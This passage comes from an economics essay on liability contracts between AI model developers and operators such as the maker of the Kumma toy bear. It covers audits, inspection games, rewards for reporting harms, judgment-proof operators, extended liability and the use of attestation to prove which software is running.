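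Enforced standards therefore act as a commitment device, which makes the companies' promises binding. Laufer and colleagues point out that the companies would be willing to pay for one, and that the standards resemble a non-linear contract that does better than a simple revenue split. Developers and operators could in principle write the same standards into a licence without waiting for a regulator.

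But this result assumes that each company's effort can be verified, which double moral hazard rules out. A contract that can penalise either company for missing its standard is a forcing contract, and it would work just as well in the original licensing example. The result shows what the companies could gain if they could prove each other's effort, but not how they could prove it.

The backfiring result also depends on the operator seeing how much the developer has invested. If it can't, then under the 0.49 standard it expects the developer to invest 0.25 and adds 0.25 itself. If the developer secretly invests nothing, the operator doesn't know to invest more. Safety falls to 0.25 and the developer's payoff falls to 0.125, so the developer has no reason to withhold its investment. Hidden effort therefore removes the harmful effect of the weak standard as well as the benefit of the strong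 ones.

Most operators are probably somewhere in between. FoloToy, for example, can test its finished teddy bear with a few thousand questions before launch. The more such tests reveal, the more a developer can rely on the operator to make up for the developer's own neglect.

The penalty needed to deter a breach also rises quickly when breaches are hard to prove. An operator gains 0.0625 by adding 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it promised, so a slightly larger penalty would deter it if the developer could prove every breach. If the developer can prove only one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 0.625, which is more than the two companies would earn together if both kept their promises.

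## Monitoring the operator's safeguards and its reports of harm

An audit lets a contract penalise the operator for missing safeguards whether or not harm has followed. Suppose an auditor tests FoloToy's filters and checks its records in a randomly chosen fraction q of periods. The operator fails the audit with probability t if its safeguards are missing and, because auditing is imperfect, with probability f if they are in place. It pays the developer a fine of F after each failure.

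Maintaining the safeguards now saves the operator money in two ways. Its share of the expected harm falls by 20s, as before, and its expected fines fall from qtF to qfF. It therefore acts if

20s + q(t − f)F ≥ 12.

If the operator's share of the loss, s, is 0.4, the developer bears the other 0.6, which is enough to make it maintain its own safeguards. The operator's share then provides 8 of the incentive it needs, and fines must provide the other 4. With t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and F = 50, this requires an audit in only one period out of ten.

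| Operator's expected cost | Safeguards in place | Safeguards missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 12 | 0 |
| Share of the harm | 4 | 12 |
| Fines | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 16.5 | 16.5 |

If each audit costs 7, auditing adds 0.7 per period. The total is 34.7, compared with 42 when the companies can only divide the loss.

The fine avoids the sharing problem because the developer's safeguards don't affect whether the operator passes. The developer expects to receive the same amount in fines however careful it is, so it still has 60 at stake in each harm.

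A test of the finished product would not have this advantage. Suppose the auditor questions the bear instead of inspecting FoloToy, and either company's safeguards reduce the chance of a failed test by 0.4. If the operator pays the developer 10 for each failed test, the operator's safeguards save it another 4 on average, which is enough to make them worthwhile. But the developer's safeguards now cost it 4 in lost fines. They are worth only 8 to the developer, so it drops them. PIRG's tests of Kumma would therefore have been a poor basis for fining FoloToy alone.

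Auditing one of the two companies is enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) remark in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that when two parties' efforts are equally important, equally costly and imperfectly observed, the return from the venture should go to the party whose effort is harder to measure. A toymaker that uses OpenAI's model can hardly audit how OpenAI trained it, so it makes sense for the developer to bear the larger share of the loss and for the operator to face the audits.

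### Which signals are worth having

Holmstrom gives a general test for whether a signal belongs in a contract, now known as the informativeness principle. Let x be the result, y the signal and a the agent's effort. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a),

because y then reveals nothing about effort to someone who already knows x. A contract that uses y as well as x can make both parties better off if and only if y is informative. The result covers very noisy signals, provided that they cost nothing to obtain and use. A contract can put a small part of the incentive on such a signal and remove some risk elsewhere.

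The principle does not quantify a signal's value, which matters when audits cost money. It also assumes a risk-averse agent, because monitoring adds nothing when a single risk-neutral agent bears the whole loss. When both companies' efforts are hidden, even risk-neutral companies can gain from a signal that helps distinguish one company's effort from the other's.

Holmstrom's proof considers only small changes in the agent's effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that the principle can fail when the agent might prefer a very different level of effort. But these exceptions require an exact coincidence among the parameters, so the practical advice still holds.

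Signals about luck can be useful too. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman looks after a machine that can also break down because of a part outside his control. If the parties can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more when the failed part wasn't one he looked after. A log showing whether a harmful reply had passed through FoloToy's filter, or whether the filter was off, would help in the same way. Evidence that a new attack had defeated every operator's filters in the same week would also help.

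The parties can also save money by looking for a signal only after a bad result, which Holmstrom calls a conditional information system. Suppose the companies audit after every harm and at no other time. When both are careful, they audit in one period out of ten, as often as under random audits, but a fine of about 15.4 is enough instead of 50. A careless operator suffers three times as many harms, so it faces three times as many audits. The saving depends on the developer learning about the harm and on the evidence surviving until the auditor arrives.

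The companies can also save money by auditing less often and setting larger fines, up to the amount the operator can pay. With a fine of 500, they could audit one period in a hundred, at a cost of 0.07 per period.

### When nobody makes the developer audit

So far we have assumed that the developer audits because it is bound by a promise to do so. Without a binding promise, auditing is itself a hidden effort that the developer may prefer to avoid. If the operator never lapses, an audit costs 7 and brings in only 0.1 × 50 = 5 from false alarms. The developer would stop auditing, and an operator that expected this would switch off its safeguards. Auditing would then be profitable, at 45 for each audit, and the developer would start auditing again.

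Game theorists call this an inspection game. Its equilibrium has each side acting unpredictably, in proportions that leave the other side indifferent. Suppose the operator lapses with probability p. An audit then earns the developer

fF + p(t − f)F = 5 + 40p,

which equals the cost of 7 when p = 0.05. The operator is indifferent when the developer audits one period in ten. So the developer audits 10 per cent of the time and the operator lapses 5 per cent of the time. The lapses add 0.4 to the total cost and the audits add 0.7, bringing it to 35.1.

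This result depends on the developer keeping the fine. If the fine went to a charity, the developer would audit only to get missing safeguards restored. Even if every audit came early enough to prevent the harm, finding a lapse would save the developer only 12, and the operator would have to lapse about 65 per cent of the time for auditing to be worthwhile.

Larger fines help up to a point. A fine of 60 reduces the rate of lapses to about 2 per cent. But above 70, fines from false alarms alone bring in more than an audit costs, so the developer audits in every period and fines careful operators as a source of income. The total rises to 41, nearly as bad as having no audits.

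More accurate audits can lead the operator to lapse more often. If the false-alarm rate fell to zero, the developer would lose the income that had covered most of its auditing costs. Auditing would then be worthwhile for the developer only if the operator lapsed about 16 per cent of the time. A developer that improves its audits should therefore also commit to carrying them out.

Such a commitment looks feasible, because each audit leaves a record that an arbitrator can count. The contract could specify the number of audits and use a public lottery to choose the dates. The developer could also pay for a year's audits in advance, so that skipping one would save it nothing. Ensuring that the audits are thorough is harder. If a hurried auditor caught only half of all lapses, the operator's gain from its safeguards would fall from 12 to 10, and the operator would drop them even though every audit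 took place on time.

### False accusations and outside auditors

When the developer is bound to audit and the fines keep the operator from ever lapsing, every failed audit is a false alarm. An arbitrator who understood this might be reluctant to enforce a fine of 50. But if operators expected leniency, they would stop maintaining their safeguards. The fine is more like an insurance deductible than a punishment for proven guilt, and describing it that way in the contract would be sensible.

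Undeserved fines cost a careful operator only 0.5 per period on average, and the developer can return this through a lower licence fee. The risk is harder to compensate for, because over 60 periods the operator has about a 45 per cent chance of paying at least one such fine, and a fine of 50 could ruin a small toymaker.

A second audit after each failure would greatly reduce this risk. If the two audits' errors are independent and the operator pays only after failing both, a careless operator pays with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a careful one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference is still 0.8, so the incentive is the same, but undeserved fines are a tenth as frequent. Second audits of careful operators would add only 0.07 per period to the cost. But two auditors who run the same automated test would probably make the same mistakes, so the second audit should use a different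 method.

An outside auditor can remove the developer's temptation to find fault for profit, but the auditor's own incentives can create new problems. The auditor has a reason to be lenient if the operator can choose and replace it, and a reason to accuse if it receives part of each fine. A fixed fee avoids both problems but gives the auditor little reason to investigate thoroughly. To check on the auditor, the developer could have a few operators switch off a safeguard in a test environment for a day, then count how many of these lapses the auditor finds.

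### Effort that moves to whatever the auditor can measure

Auditors can test a filter more easily than they can judge how attentively FoloToy's staff read flagged conversations. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why this matters with the example of teachers paid for their pupils' test scores, who may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or creative thinking, which the test does not measure.

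In their model, an agent divides attention between tasks, and more work on one task can make work on the others more costly. Suppose that only task 1 can be measured. For a risk-neutral agent, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of effort on tasks 1 and 2. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort on task 2 that the agent gives up for each extra unit on task 1. The reward should therefore equal the marginal value of effort on the measured task minus the value of the effort it displaces on the other. If the tasks support each other, the ratio is negative and the reward should be larger.

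Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best linear contract has no incentive pay. The owner of a house can measure whether a builder finishes remodelling it on time, but not how much care he takes over details. The builder is willing to do some work for a fixed wage, and the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for finishing on time would draw all of his attention away from the details, so a fixed wage is best even if he is risk-neutral.

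The same thing can happen to an operator. Suppose it spends its 12 on staff time, which it can use to maintain a filter or review conversations, and the auditor tests only the filter.

| How the operator uses its staff | Reduction in the probability of harm | Chance of failing an audit |
|---|---|---|
| It hires nobody | 0 | 90% |
| Half on the filter, half on review | 0.2 | 30% |
| All on the filter | 0.12 | 10% |

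The operator again bears 0.4 of the loss and pays 50 for each failed audit. If the developer audits 15 per cent of periods, the operator hires the staff and divides their time equally. If it audits more than 32 per cent of periods, the operator moves everyone to the filter, because it saves more in fines than it loses through extra harm. The probability of harm rises from 0.1 to 0.18, and the total cost, excluding audits, rises from 34 back to 42. The operator does as much work as before and passes more audits, but the harm this work prevents is now worth only as much as the work costs.

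One remedy is to audit less often, and another is to divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest. A developer could run the filter on its own servers, where both companies can count its calls, and leave the operator to concentrate on review. A third remedy is to restrict the other work that competes for the agent's attention, since reducing what the agent gains from that work encourages effort on a task just as rewarding the task does. A contract could prohibit an operator from moving its review staff to other work in the months after a launch.

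### Contracts in which the AI provider is the party watched

Several recent papers apply contract theory to AI services, but in them the client has to monitor the provider. The client can't tell which model the provider is running, so the provider may substitute a cheaper one. The papers' methods are still useful for monitoring an operator.

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (March 2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study a client that gets a cheap, rough signal of quality and can then pay for a better one. The contract specifies which rough signals lead to an inspection and what the provider earns in each case. They prove that the best contract can be computed efficiently if the number of possible models is small. The best contract aimed at the most expensive model can also be computed efficiently if the two signals are independent, and one of the best such contracts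 then pays for at most a single combination of signals. In general, even finding a near-optimal contract is computationally intractable.

A test of the method used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, and three OpenAI models that the provider might use. The rough signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with a reference answer. The best contract inspects only short answers. It pays $0.47 for a short answer that beats the reference and $0.03 for any long answer. The client's expected gain is $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than under the best contract without selective inspection. These figures are calculated from benchmark data with an assumed value of $2 for a good answer, and no real provider was choosing models in response to the contract.

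Saig and colleagues also show that no best contract exists when the client can commit to random inspections and offer unlimited payments, because the client can always do better by inspecting less often and paying more when it does inspect. A best contract does exist if the client cannot commit to inspections, as in the inspection game, or if an inspection can never increase the payment. A deposit that the operator forfeits after a failed audit would meet the second condition.

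In October, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, considered clients who can leave whenever they like. Ordinary performance pay can fail with such clients. A client who pays per success and leaves after the first one makes only one payment, so the provider prefers whichever model has the lower cost per success. In their coding data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 per cent, but Opus costs more than three times as much to run, so the provider would use Sonnet. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails, because a client who leaves after the first failure never pays.

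The proposed contract pays a fixed sum if the whole record is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheaper one. It has the lowest maximum payment of any contract that works no matter when the client leaves. That payment must be larger when the promised model costs more or when the two models' results are harder to tell apart.

In the audits above, a careful operator is nine times as likely to pass as a careless one, and a careless operator is nine times as likely to fail as a careful one. Under the rule, the operator would therefore earn its bonus if it had passed at least as many audits as it had failed. A developer could abuse this by ending the contract as soon as failures outnumbered passes, which would happen to a careful operator at some point with a probability of one in nine. Velasevic and colleagues deal with such cases by relaxing the threshold, which requires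 a larger payment. If the developer could withhold the bonus only when failures exceeded passes by two, the probability would fall to one in 81.

Their contract is designed to deter the provider from using one alternative model, and it may not deter the use of others. With synthetic data, they found that the provider could still be willing to use a model that was both worse and more expensive than the targeted one. In a test on Claude models, however, a contract designed to deter one cheaper model deterred all the others on the leaderboard. They assume that the client has enough bargaining power to set the terms, which a large developer probably has over a toymaker.

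Sreenivas and Larson's *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (August 2026) lets the agent choose a model and how much text it generates while reasoning. Accuracy rises with the amount of text but levels off at a ceiling that depends on the model. The agent receives a fixed share of the value of accurate answers and pays for the computing. As that share is set higher, the agent first spends more on the cheaper model, then switches to the better one at a threshold.

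They fitted the model to six small open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. For two versions of Llama on the mathematics questions, the agent should switch to the larger model at a share of 0.37 according to the formula, and an agent that learned by trial and error switched at 0.41. By their formulas, the client would prefer to pay about 0.23, but the agent won't use the larger model at that price, so the client does best to pay 0.37.

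An operator that chooses between a cheap filter and a good one may behave similarly. A somewhat larger share of the loss might only lead it to spend more hours adjusting the cheap filter, while a slight further increase would make it buy the good one. But Sreenivas and Larson assume that the client observes the quality of the output, and a developer judging an operator's safeguards rarely has anything as clear as the answer to a mathematics problem. Sreenivas and Larson also find that a fixed cost of checking every answer affects whether the contract is worth having but not the best share. They leave random checks to future work.

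### Proving which software is running

Saig and colleagues cite Cai and colleagues, who tested many ways to detect a substituted model and concluded that detection is hard from the responses alone. Cai and colleagues suggest hardware-assisted verification as one alternative.

The usual technique is remote attestation. When the operator's machine starts, a secure chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software the machine loads, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer compares this fingerprint with that of the agreed software, and the two won't match if even one line of the filter's code has changed. An operator that runs a model in its own cloud could use this to prove that it had loaded the agreed filter and settings, without showing the developer any conversations.

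Attestation proves what a particular machine loaded, but not that the filter works well or that every conversation goes through that machine. The operator might attest one copy and serve its customers from another. The developer can make this harder by encrypting the model's weights and releasing the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation, but this doesn't help once the operator has an unencrypted copy. Attestation also can't show whether anybody reads the flagged conversations, or whether the toymaker entered the user's correct age.

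Attestation makes some safeguards verifiable, so the contract can require those and use the loss share to motivate the rest. Suppose the operator's safety cost of 12 consists of 9 for a filter and 3 for human review, and each reduces the probability of harm by 0.1. Without attestation, an operator that bears 0.4 of the loss pays for the review but not the filter, because each saves it 4 in expected losses. If attestation covers the filter, the contract can require it, and the companies reach the first best without any audits, apart from the cost of attestation. Attesting the filter would be less useful if the review were the expensive part, because the operator would still have no reason to do the review.

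### When the operator is the one who would find the harm

An operator that has to pay for the harms it finds has little reason to look for them. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) examines this problem in security outsourcing, where neither the client nor its provider automatically knows that a breach has occurred. Clients commonly hire one provider both to prevent and to detect breaches. That provider has a strong reason not to put effort into detection, since each breach it finds is evidence that its prevention failed.

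Hiring a second provider for detection reduces this problem, but the interests of the client and the two providers are then no longer aligned, and the client loses the benefit of having prevention and detection support each other. For instance, the company that runs a filter probably knows which attacks the filter handles badly, and therefore where to look for harm. Cezar and colleagues show that separation can leave the client worse off than having one provider do both, and propose a contract that does better than either arrangement on several measures.

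Consumer groups can help detect problems in products that anyone can buy, but a contract for a bank's internal loan assistant has to rely more on the operator's own reports.

### Paying less for a harm that one reports

Suppose an operator learns about every harm, and outsiders discover half of those it conceals. If it bears the same share of the loss whether it reports a harm or outsiders discover it, it conceals every harm, because it pays for only half of them. At a share of 0.4, its expected payment per harm falls from 40 to 20. Its safeguards then save it 4 in payments for harm and 4 in fines, a total of 8, which is less than their cost of 12, so it drops them. The developer's expected payment per harm also falls, from 60 to 30, and it drops its safeguards too.

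The contract could also include a surcharge of 40 when outsiders discover a harm that the operator concealed. The surcharge would go to a third party so that the developer doesn't profit from concealment.

| Operator's share of the loss | Payment if it reports | Average payment if it conceals | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 40 | Reports |
| 0.6 | 60 | 50 | Conceals |
| 0.8 | 80 | 60 | Conceals |

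Raising the share from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the operator's real stake by only 10, and the developer no longer hears about half of the harms, so it loses the chance to fix the faults in its model that caused them. In de Janvry and Sadoulet's model of sharecropping, the best terms depend on how much unreported output is worth to the tenant and how well the landlord can supervise directly. They argue that the same reasoning applies to franchising and taxes.

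A surcharge for concealing a harm has the same effect as a discount for reporting it. If outsiders discover a concealed harm with probability d and the operator must then pay H, it reports as long as the payment for a reported harm is no more than dH, which is 0.5 × 80 = 40 in the example. The discount doesn't make the operator less careful, because it would have paid 40 on average if it had concealed the harm. A similar proposal appeared in security outsourcing in 2010, when G5 Cybersecurity's *Want Better Security?* described contracts that penalise a provider for a breach but reward it if it reveals the breach itself.

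The discount has to be larger if the operator must spend money to find harms. Suppose looking costs 0.5 per period, and an operator that doesn't look never learns about a harm unless outsiders find it. With both companies' safeguards in place, a harm occurs in one period out of ten, so reporting has to save the operator at least 5 per harm. The contract could reduce the payment for a reported harm from 40 to 35. But the operator would then gain less from prevention, so the developer would have to audit 12.5 per cent of periods instead of 10 per cent. Alternatively, the contract could raise the payment for a concealed harm from 80 to 90, if the operator could afford it.

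Loss shares motivate the operator poorly when outsiders discover few harms. If they found only one concealed harm in ten, the operator would have to owe 400 on discovery before it would report a harm and pay 40. If H stays at 80, the payment for a reported harm must fall to 8. Safeguards then save the operator only 1.6 in payments for harm, and the rest of its incentive has to come from auditing 26 per cent of periods. The total is about 35.8, still well below 42. The developer bears 92 of each reported loss, which is more than enough to keep it careful but also gives it a strong reason to discourage reports or help the operator hide the harm.

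Auditing after each reported harm can discourage reporting, even though it looked economical earlier. A fine of 15.4 adds an expected 1.5 to a careful operator's cost of reporting and 13.9 to a careless one's. If concealment costs 45 on average and the operator pays 40 for a reported harm, the careful operator reports and the careless one conceals. The developer would then receive reports mainly from the operators it least needs to worry about. Random audits avoid this because the operator faces the same chance of an audit whether or not it reports.

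## Operators that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The loss shares and fines described so far work only if the operator can pay them. A toymaker that owes 60 after a harm but has assets of 15 will pay 15 and close. Economists call any cap on what a party may have to pay "limited liability", whether the cap comes from the party's assets, the law or the contract. A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything a court orders it to.

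Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a party with assets of $30,000 that might cause harm of $100,000. It can lose only $30,000, so it treats the accident as if the harm were $30,000. It therefore takes too little care and may also take up activities that aren't worth their risk.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a risk-neutral party with assets y that might cause harm h. It chooses its care x, measured by what the care costs, to minimise

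x + p(x) × min(y, h),

where p(x) is the probability of harm. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x) × h, so a party with assets below h is too careless, and the poorer it is, the less care it takes.

In the all-or-nothing example, safeguards that cost 12 are worthwhile for the operator only if it has at least 60 to lose. An operator with assets of less than 60 will therefore drop them, whatever share of the loss the contract assigns to it. The threshold falls to 54 if the operator pays the 12 out of the same assets, because victims can't collect money already spent on safeguards.

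### When harm is rare and very large

The problem is much worse for disasters. Suppose a harm is 200 times as costly as before and 1/200 as likely. The loss is then 20,000, or $20 billion, and its probability is 0.0025 if neither company acts, 0.0015 if one does and 0.0005 if both do. Each company's safeguards still cost 12 and reduce expected harm by 20, so they are as worthwhile as before. But an operator with assets of 100 saves only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 by maintaining its safeguards.

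The developer could offer a bonus for every period without a disaster. Safeguards raise the operator's chance of earning it by only 0.001, so the bonus would have to be about 12,000. When both companies are careful, they avoid disaster in 1,999 periods out of 2,000, so the developer would pay it nearly every time. The developer couldn't recover the money through a higher licence fee, because an operator with 100 can't pay nearly 12,000 in advance. If a bank lent the operator the money, the bank would face the same problem, since it would lose its loan in a disaster and couldn't see the safeguards either.

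The bonus would also make the developer careless. After a disaster, the developer would not have to pay the 12,000, so it would be only about 8,000 worse off. Its own safeguards would then cost it 12 but reduce its expected loss by only 8.

Audits avoid these problems because safeguards change the chance of failing an audit far more than they change the chance of a disaster. For safeguards to save the operator 12 in expected penalties, the penalty must equal 12 divided by the reduction in the probability of incurring it, so a penalty for failing an audit can be much smaller than one for a disaster.

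| What triggers the penalty | Reduction in its probability due to safeguards | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| The original harm | 0.2 | 60 |
| The rare disaster | 0.001 | 12,000 |
| A failed audit, with audits in 30 per cent of periods | 0.24 | 50 |

The audits have the same error rates as before, but they must be about three times as frequent as in the earlier example, where the operator's share of the loss provided two thirds of its incentive. At 7 each, they cost 2.1 per period. If the developer pays whatever the operator can't, it stands to lose nearly 20,000 and maintains its own safeguards, so the total is 36.1. If the disaster became ten times rarer and ten times larger, the penalty for causing it would have to rise to 120,000, but a fine of 50 for a failed audit would still be enough.

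Repeated fines can use up an operator's assets, though. A careful operator with assets of 100 is fined for a false alarm about once in 33 periods, and after two fines it has nothing left to forfeit. The developer would probably need to confirm each failure with a second audit and require the operator to replace any forfeited money before it continues using the model.

### Penalties for conduct and penalties for results

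Shavell finds a similar advantage in liability law. Under strict liability, a party pays for any harm it causes, so taking care only makes liability less likely. A negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less than due care, so taking due care frees it from liability altogether.

Suppose the operator in the original example has assets of 40 and works with a careful developer. Under strict liability, its safeguards save it 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is too little to make them worthwhile. Under a negligence rule, they save it 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is just enough. Shavell proves that under negligence, parties start to take full care at asset levels below the harm they might cause.

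A negligence rule does little to prevent rare disasters. It would raise what the operator with assets of 100 saves from 0.1 to 0.15, because a court examines the operator's conduct only after a disaster. An audit therefore has to take place before any disaster. Direct safety regulation, one of the remedies Shavell considers, has the same advantage of acting beforehand, because it makes precautions a condition of engaging in the activity.

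Shavell notes two limits of such regulation, and both apply to audits. First, whoever sets the requirements must know which precautions to require, which is hard with a new kind of AI product. Second, a party that complies pays nothing towards the remaining harm, so it may launch a product that is too dangerous even with every safeguard in place.

### How a larger stake can make a poor operator reckless

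Making a poor operator responsible for as much of the loss as possible can backfire. Ghatak and Pandey (2000) show why in *Contract choice in agriculture with joint moral hazard in effort and risk*. In their model, a tenant farmer with no wealth makes hidden choices about how hard to work and how risky a technique to use. Harder work raises the average harvest, while a riskier technique makes good and bad harvests more extreme without changing the average. Fertiliser use is one example of a hidden, risky choice, since studies have found that it makes yields more variable, and landlords in North Indian villages told Pandey that monitoring it was too costly.

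Under a fixed rent, the tenant keeps everything the harvest yields above the rent and loses nothing more once it falls below that level. He works fairly hard, but he also takes excessive risks, because he gains from good harvests while the landlord bears the losses from bad ones. A fixed wage removes his incentive both to take those risks and to work.

A fixed rent would be the best linear contract if only the tenant's effort were hidden, and a fixed wage would achieve the first best if only his technique were hidden. When both are hidden, the wage is never best, and a share of the crop can be better than a fixed rent. Sharing the crop is more likely to be better if hard work has little effect on the harvest or quickly becomes exhausting. Ghatak and Pandey predict that harvests should vary more where tenants keep a larger share, but they don't test this.

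An operator with assets of 100 might face a similar choice between two ways to launch. A cautious launch is certain to cause small harms totaling 30. A risky launch has a one-in-ten chance of causing a harm of 400 and otherwise causes none. The cautious launch is better for the pair, because the risky one causes an average harm of 40.

| Operator's share of the loss | Its expected cost if cautious | Its expected cost if risky | What it chooses |
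|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 8 | Cautious |
| 0.3 | 9 | 10 | Cautious |
| 0.6 | 18 | 10 | Risky |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | Risky |

If the operator's share of the loss is above one third, it prefers to gamble, because it pays its full share of the small harms but not of the large one. If it also had to pay a licence fee of 50 in advance, the threshold would fall to one sixth. A poor operator should therefore bear a modest share of the loss, and audits should provide the rest of its incentive.

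### Making the developer pay what the operator cannot

If victims of the rare disaster can sue only the operator, they recover 100 and bear the other 19,900 themselves. Neither company then has much reason to prevent the disaster. Extended liability makes the developer pay the shortfall. Shavell describes the same idea in rules that make employers liable for their employees, or parents for their children. He expects such rules to reduce risk to the extent that the added party has assets at stake and can control the injurer's behavior.

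| Arrangement | Who maintains safeguards | Total cost, including harm to victims |
|---|---|---|
| Victims bear the shortfall | Neither | 50 |
| The developer bears it but cannot check the operator | Developer only | 42 |
| The developer bears it and audits the operator | Both | 36.1 |

The developer now saves 19.9 by maintaining its own safeguards. It would also save 19.9 if the operator maintained the other set, which costs only 12, so it has a reason to pay the operator to do so. It could offer a discount of, say, 15 on the licence fee to an operator that can prove its safeguards are in place, refuse operators that look careless, or pay for audits.

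The fee also affects which products reach the market. A developer that can't check the operator expects to pay a shortfall of about 30 per period and will charge at least that. An operator whose product would earn only 20 then won't launch it. This is the right outcome, because the harm would cost more than the product is worth. If the victims bore the shortfall, the same operator would face an expected loss of at most 0.25 and would launch the product.

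All of this works only if the developer can pay for the harm. Its safeguards are worth $12 million to it only if it has at least $12 billion to lose, so a developer worth $5 billion would neglect them too. Shavell cites work by Boyd and Ingberman in which parties facing extended liability keep less capital to limit what they can lose. A developer might do this by licensing its model through a subsidiary with few assets.

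### When extended liability backfires

Extended liability can also make the operator less careful. Rohan Pitchford showed this in 1995 for banks that lend to polluting firms. A bank that may have to pay a firm's victims charges the firm for that risk, which leaves the firm with less to lose from an accident.

The same effect appears in the original example, with a loss of 100, if only the operator has safeguards to maintain. An operator with assets of 65 maintains them because they cost 12 and reduce its expected liability by 13. Now suppose the developer must pay whatever the operator cannot, and can charge the operator in advance for the expected cost. Even if the developer expected the operator to maintain its safeguards, it would have to charge 15. That would leave the operator with 50, and the safeguards would reduce its expected liability by only 10. The operator therefore drops them,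 the developer has to charge 35, and the total expected cost of harm and safeguards rises from 42 to 50.

This result depends on the operator having enough assets to be careful in the first place. An operator with assets of 100 facing a loss of 20,000 would not be careful on its own account even without the charge, so the charge has almost no incentive to weaken. The result also depends on bargaining power. Dieter Balkenborg found in 2001 that greater liability for a lender increases accidents if the lender's bargaining power is below a certain level, but not if it is above it. Large developers probably have more bargaining power than most toymakers, which makes the harmful case less likely.

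Pitchford's lender does nothing to prevent accidents. *Three Essays in Environmental Economics* (Anyangah 2005) is closer to the licensing problem because both parties take hidden precautions. A manager borrows money for a project that could damage the environment, and the lender can reduce the damage by advising and overseeing the firm. The manager repays the lender with a fixed sum and a share of the remaining profit, which would correspond to a fixed fee and a royalty in a licence.

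Making the lender liable leads both parties to take more care if the worst possible damage exceeds the firm's assets, and otherwise changes neither the contract nor their care. A liable lender could lose its own money in a bad accident, so it has a reason to be careful even with a smaller share of the profit. The manager can then keep a larger share, which gives the manager more reason to be careful too. This eases the sharing problem, because losses that would have fallen on victims now give the lender an incentive.

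In return, the manager owes the lender a larger fixed sum, which makes the firm more likely to fail at any given level of care. Making the lender pay only part of the shortfall has the same effects, but weaker.

Anyangah states in two introductory passages that extended liability reduces precaution, but in the abstract, formal results and conclusion that it increases precaution. The model also assumes that the manager has all the bargaining power and the lender has unlimited wealth. It is encouraging evidence for extended liability under double moral hazard, but one theoretical model with these assumptions can't establish how a licence for an AI system would work.

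### Rich and poor operators under the same rule

A developer supplies many different operators. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, ask who should pay when a consumer uses a product and injures someone else. In the licensing case, the developer corresponds to the manufacturer and the operator to the consumer.

If consumers can pay for the harm they cause, it is best to hold only them liable. If they have limited assets and are all alike, the best rule is residual-manufacturer liability, in which the consumer pays first and the manufacturer pays the rest, as under extended liability.

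The rule has drawbacks when consumers differ. If the amount they would pay for the product is related to how much harm they tend to cause, the manufacturer sells the wrong quantity. If they differ in wealth, richer consumers subsidise poorer ones and the manufacturer adds too many safety features, as Hay and Spier explain in a 2003 draft. In either case, it may be better to hold only the consumer liable.

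The subsidy could be large in the rare-disaster example. Suppose half of a developer's operators could pay the whole 20,000 and the other half have assets of only 100. If the developer can't check anybody's safeguards and expects a shortfall of 30 from each poor operator, it has to add 15 to everybody's fee. Each rich operator then pays 15 for a risk it doesn't impose on the developer, and each poor one pays only half the cost of its own risk. Some rich operators may leave, even though they have the best reason to be careful.

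A developer can avoid much of this by charging each operator according to its assets and safeguards. This is practical when lawyers negotiate a contract with a bank, but less so when the developer sells access to anyone with an email address and a credit card. Hay and Spier's objections are strongest in the second case.

### Losing access to the model

Losing access to the model penalizes even an operator with no cash, if the operator expects to earn more with the model than without it.

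Suppose the developer withdraws access whenever the operator fails an audit. Let V be what access is worth to the operator at the start of the next period, counting all its later profits, and let a dollar next period be worth 90 cents today. With audits in a fraction q of periods and the same error rates t and f as before, the operator maintains its safeguards if

0.9 × q(t − f) × V ≥ 12.

If the developer audits 30 per cent of periods, V must be at least 56. The value of access to a careful operator is

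V = g / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − qf)),

where g is its profit per period after paying for safeguards. The threat therefore works if g is at least about 7.

The threat is nearly useless if the developer waits for a disaster, because V would then have to exceed 13,000. Ghatak and Pandey mention a similar remedy in farming, where the landlord threatens to evict a tenant who used the wrong technique. In the models they have in mind, a bad harvest reveals the technique, but an AI disaster seldom shows what the operator did.

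The threat of cutting off access works only if the developer leaves the operator some profit. The developer might recover that profit by charging an entry fee, since an operator with 100 could afford to pay 56. But the developer would then gain by finding fault with one operator and selling its place to another. Competition between operators can also eliminate the profit. A company that adds a thin layer of software to somebody else's model may earn so little that losing access wouldn't matter much to it.

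The threat is even weaker when the operator can switch to another developer. V includes only what the operator would lose by switching to its best alternative, and the people who tested the Kumma toy bear could switch it to a model from Mistral. If switching costs a toymaker 5, V is about 5. An operator that can sign up again under another name loses even less.

The developer must also be willing to carry out the threat. A large developer would lose almost nothing by suspending a small toymaker, but a great deal by suspending a customer that provides a tenth of its revenue. Such a customer may reasonably doubt that the developer would end the relationship over a single failed audit.

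An operator that is about to leave the market loses little if the developer cuts off its access. Suppose an operator earns 20 per period before paying for safeguards and knows when it will close. If it is audited in 30 per cent of periods, it drops its safeguards for the last eight periods, because its remaining profits are too small to justify the cost of safeguards. A deposit of 50, paid at signing, would prevent this if the developer returned it only after the product had closed, minus any fines.

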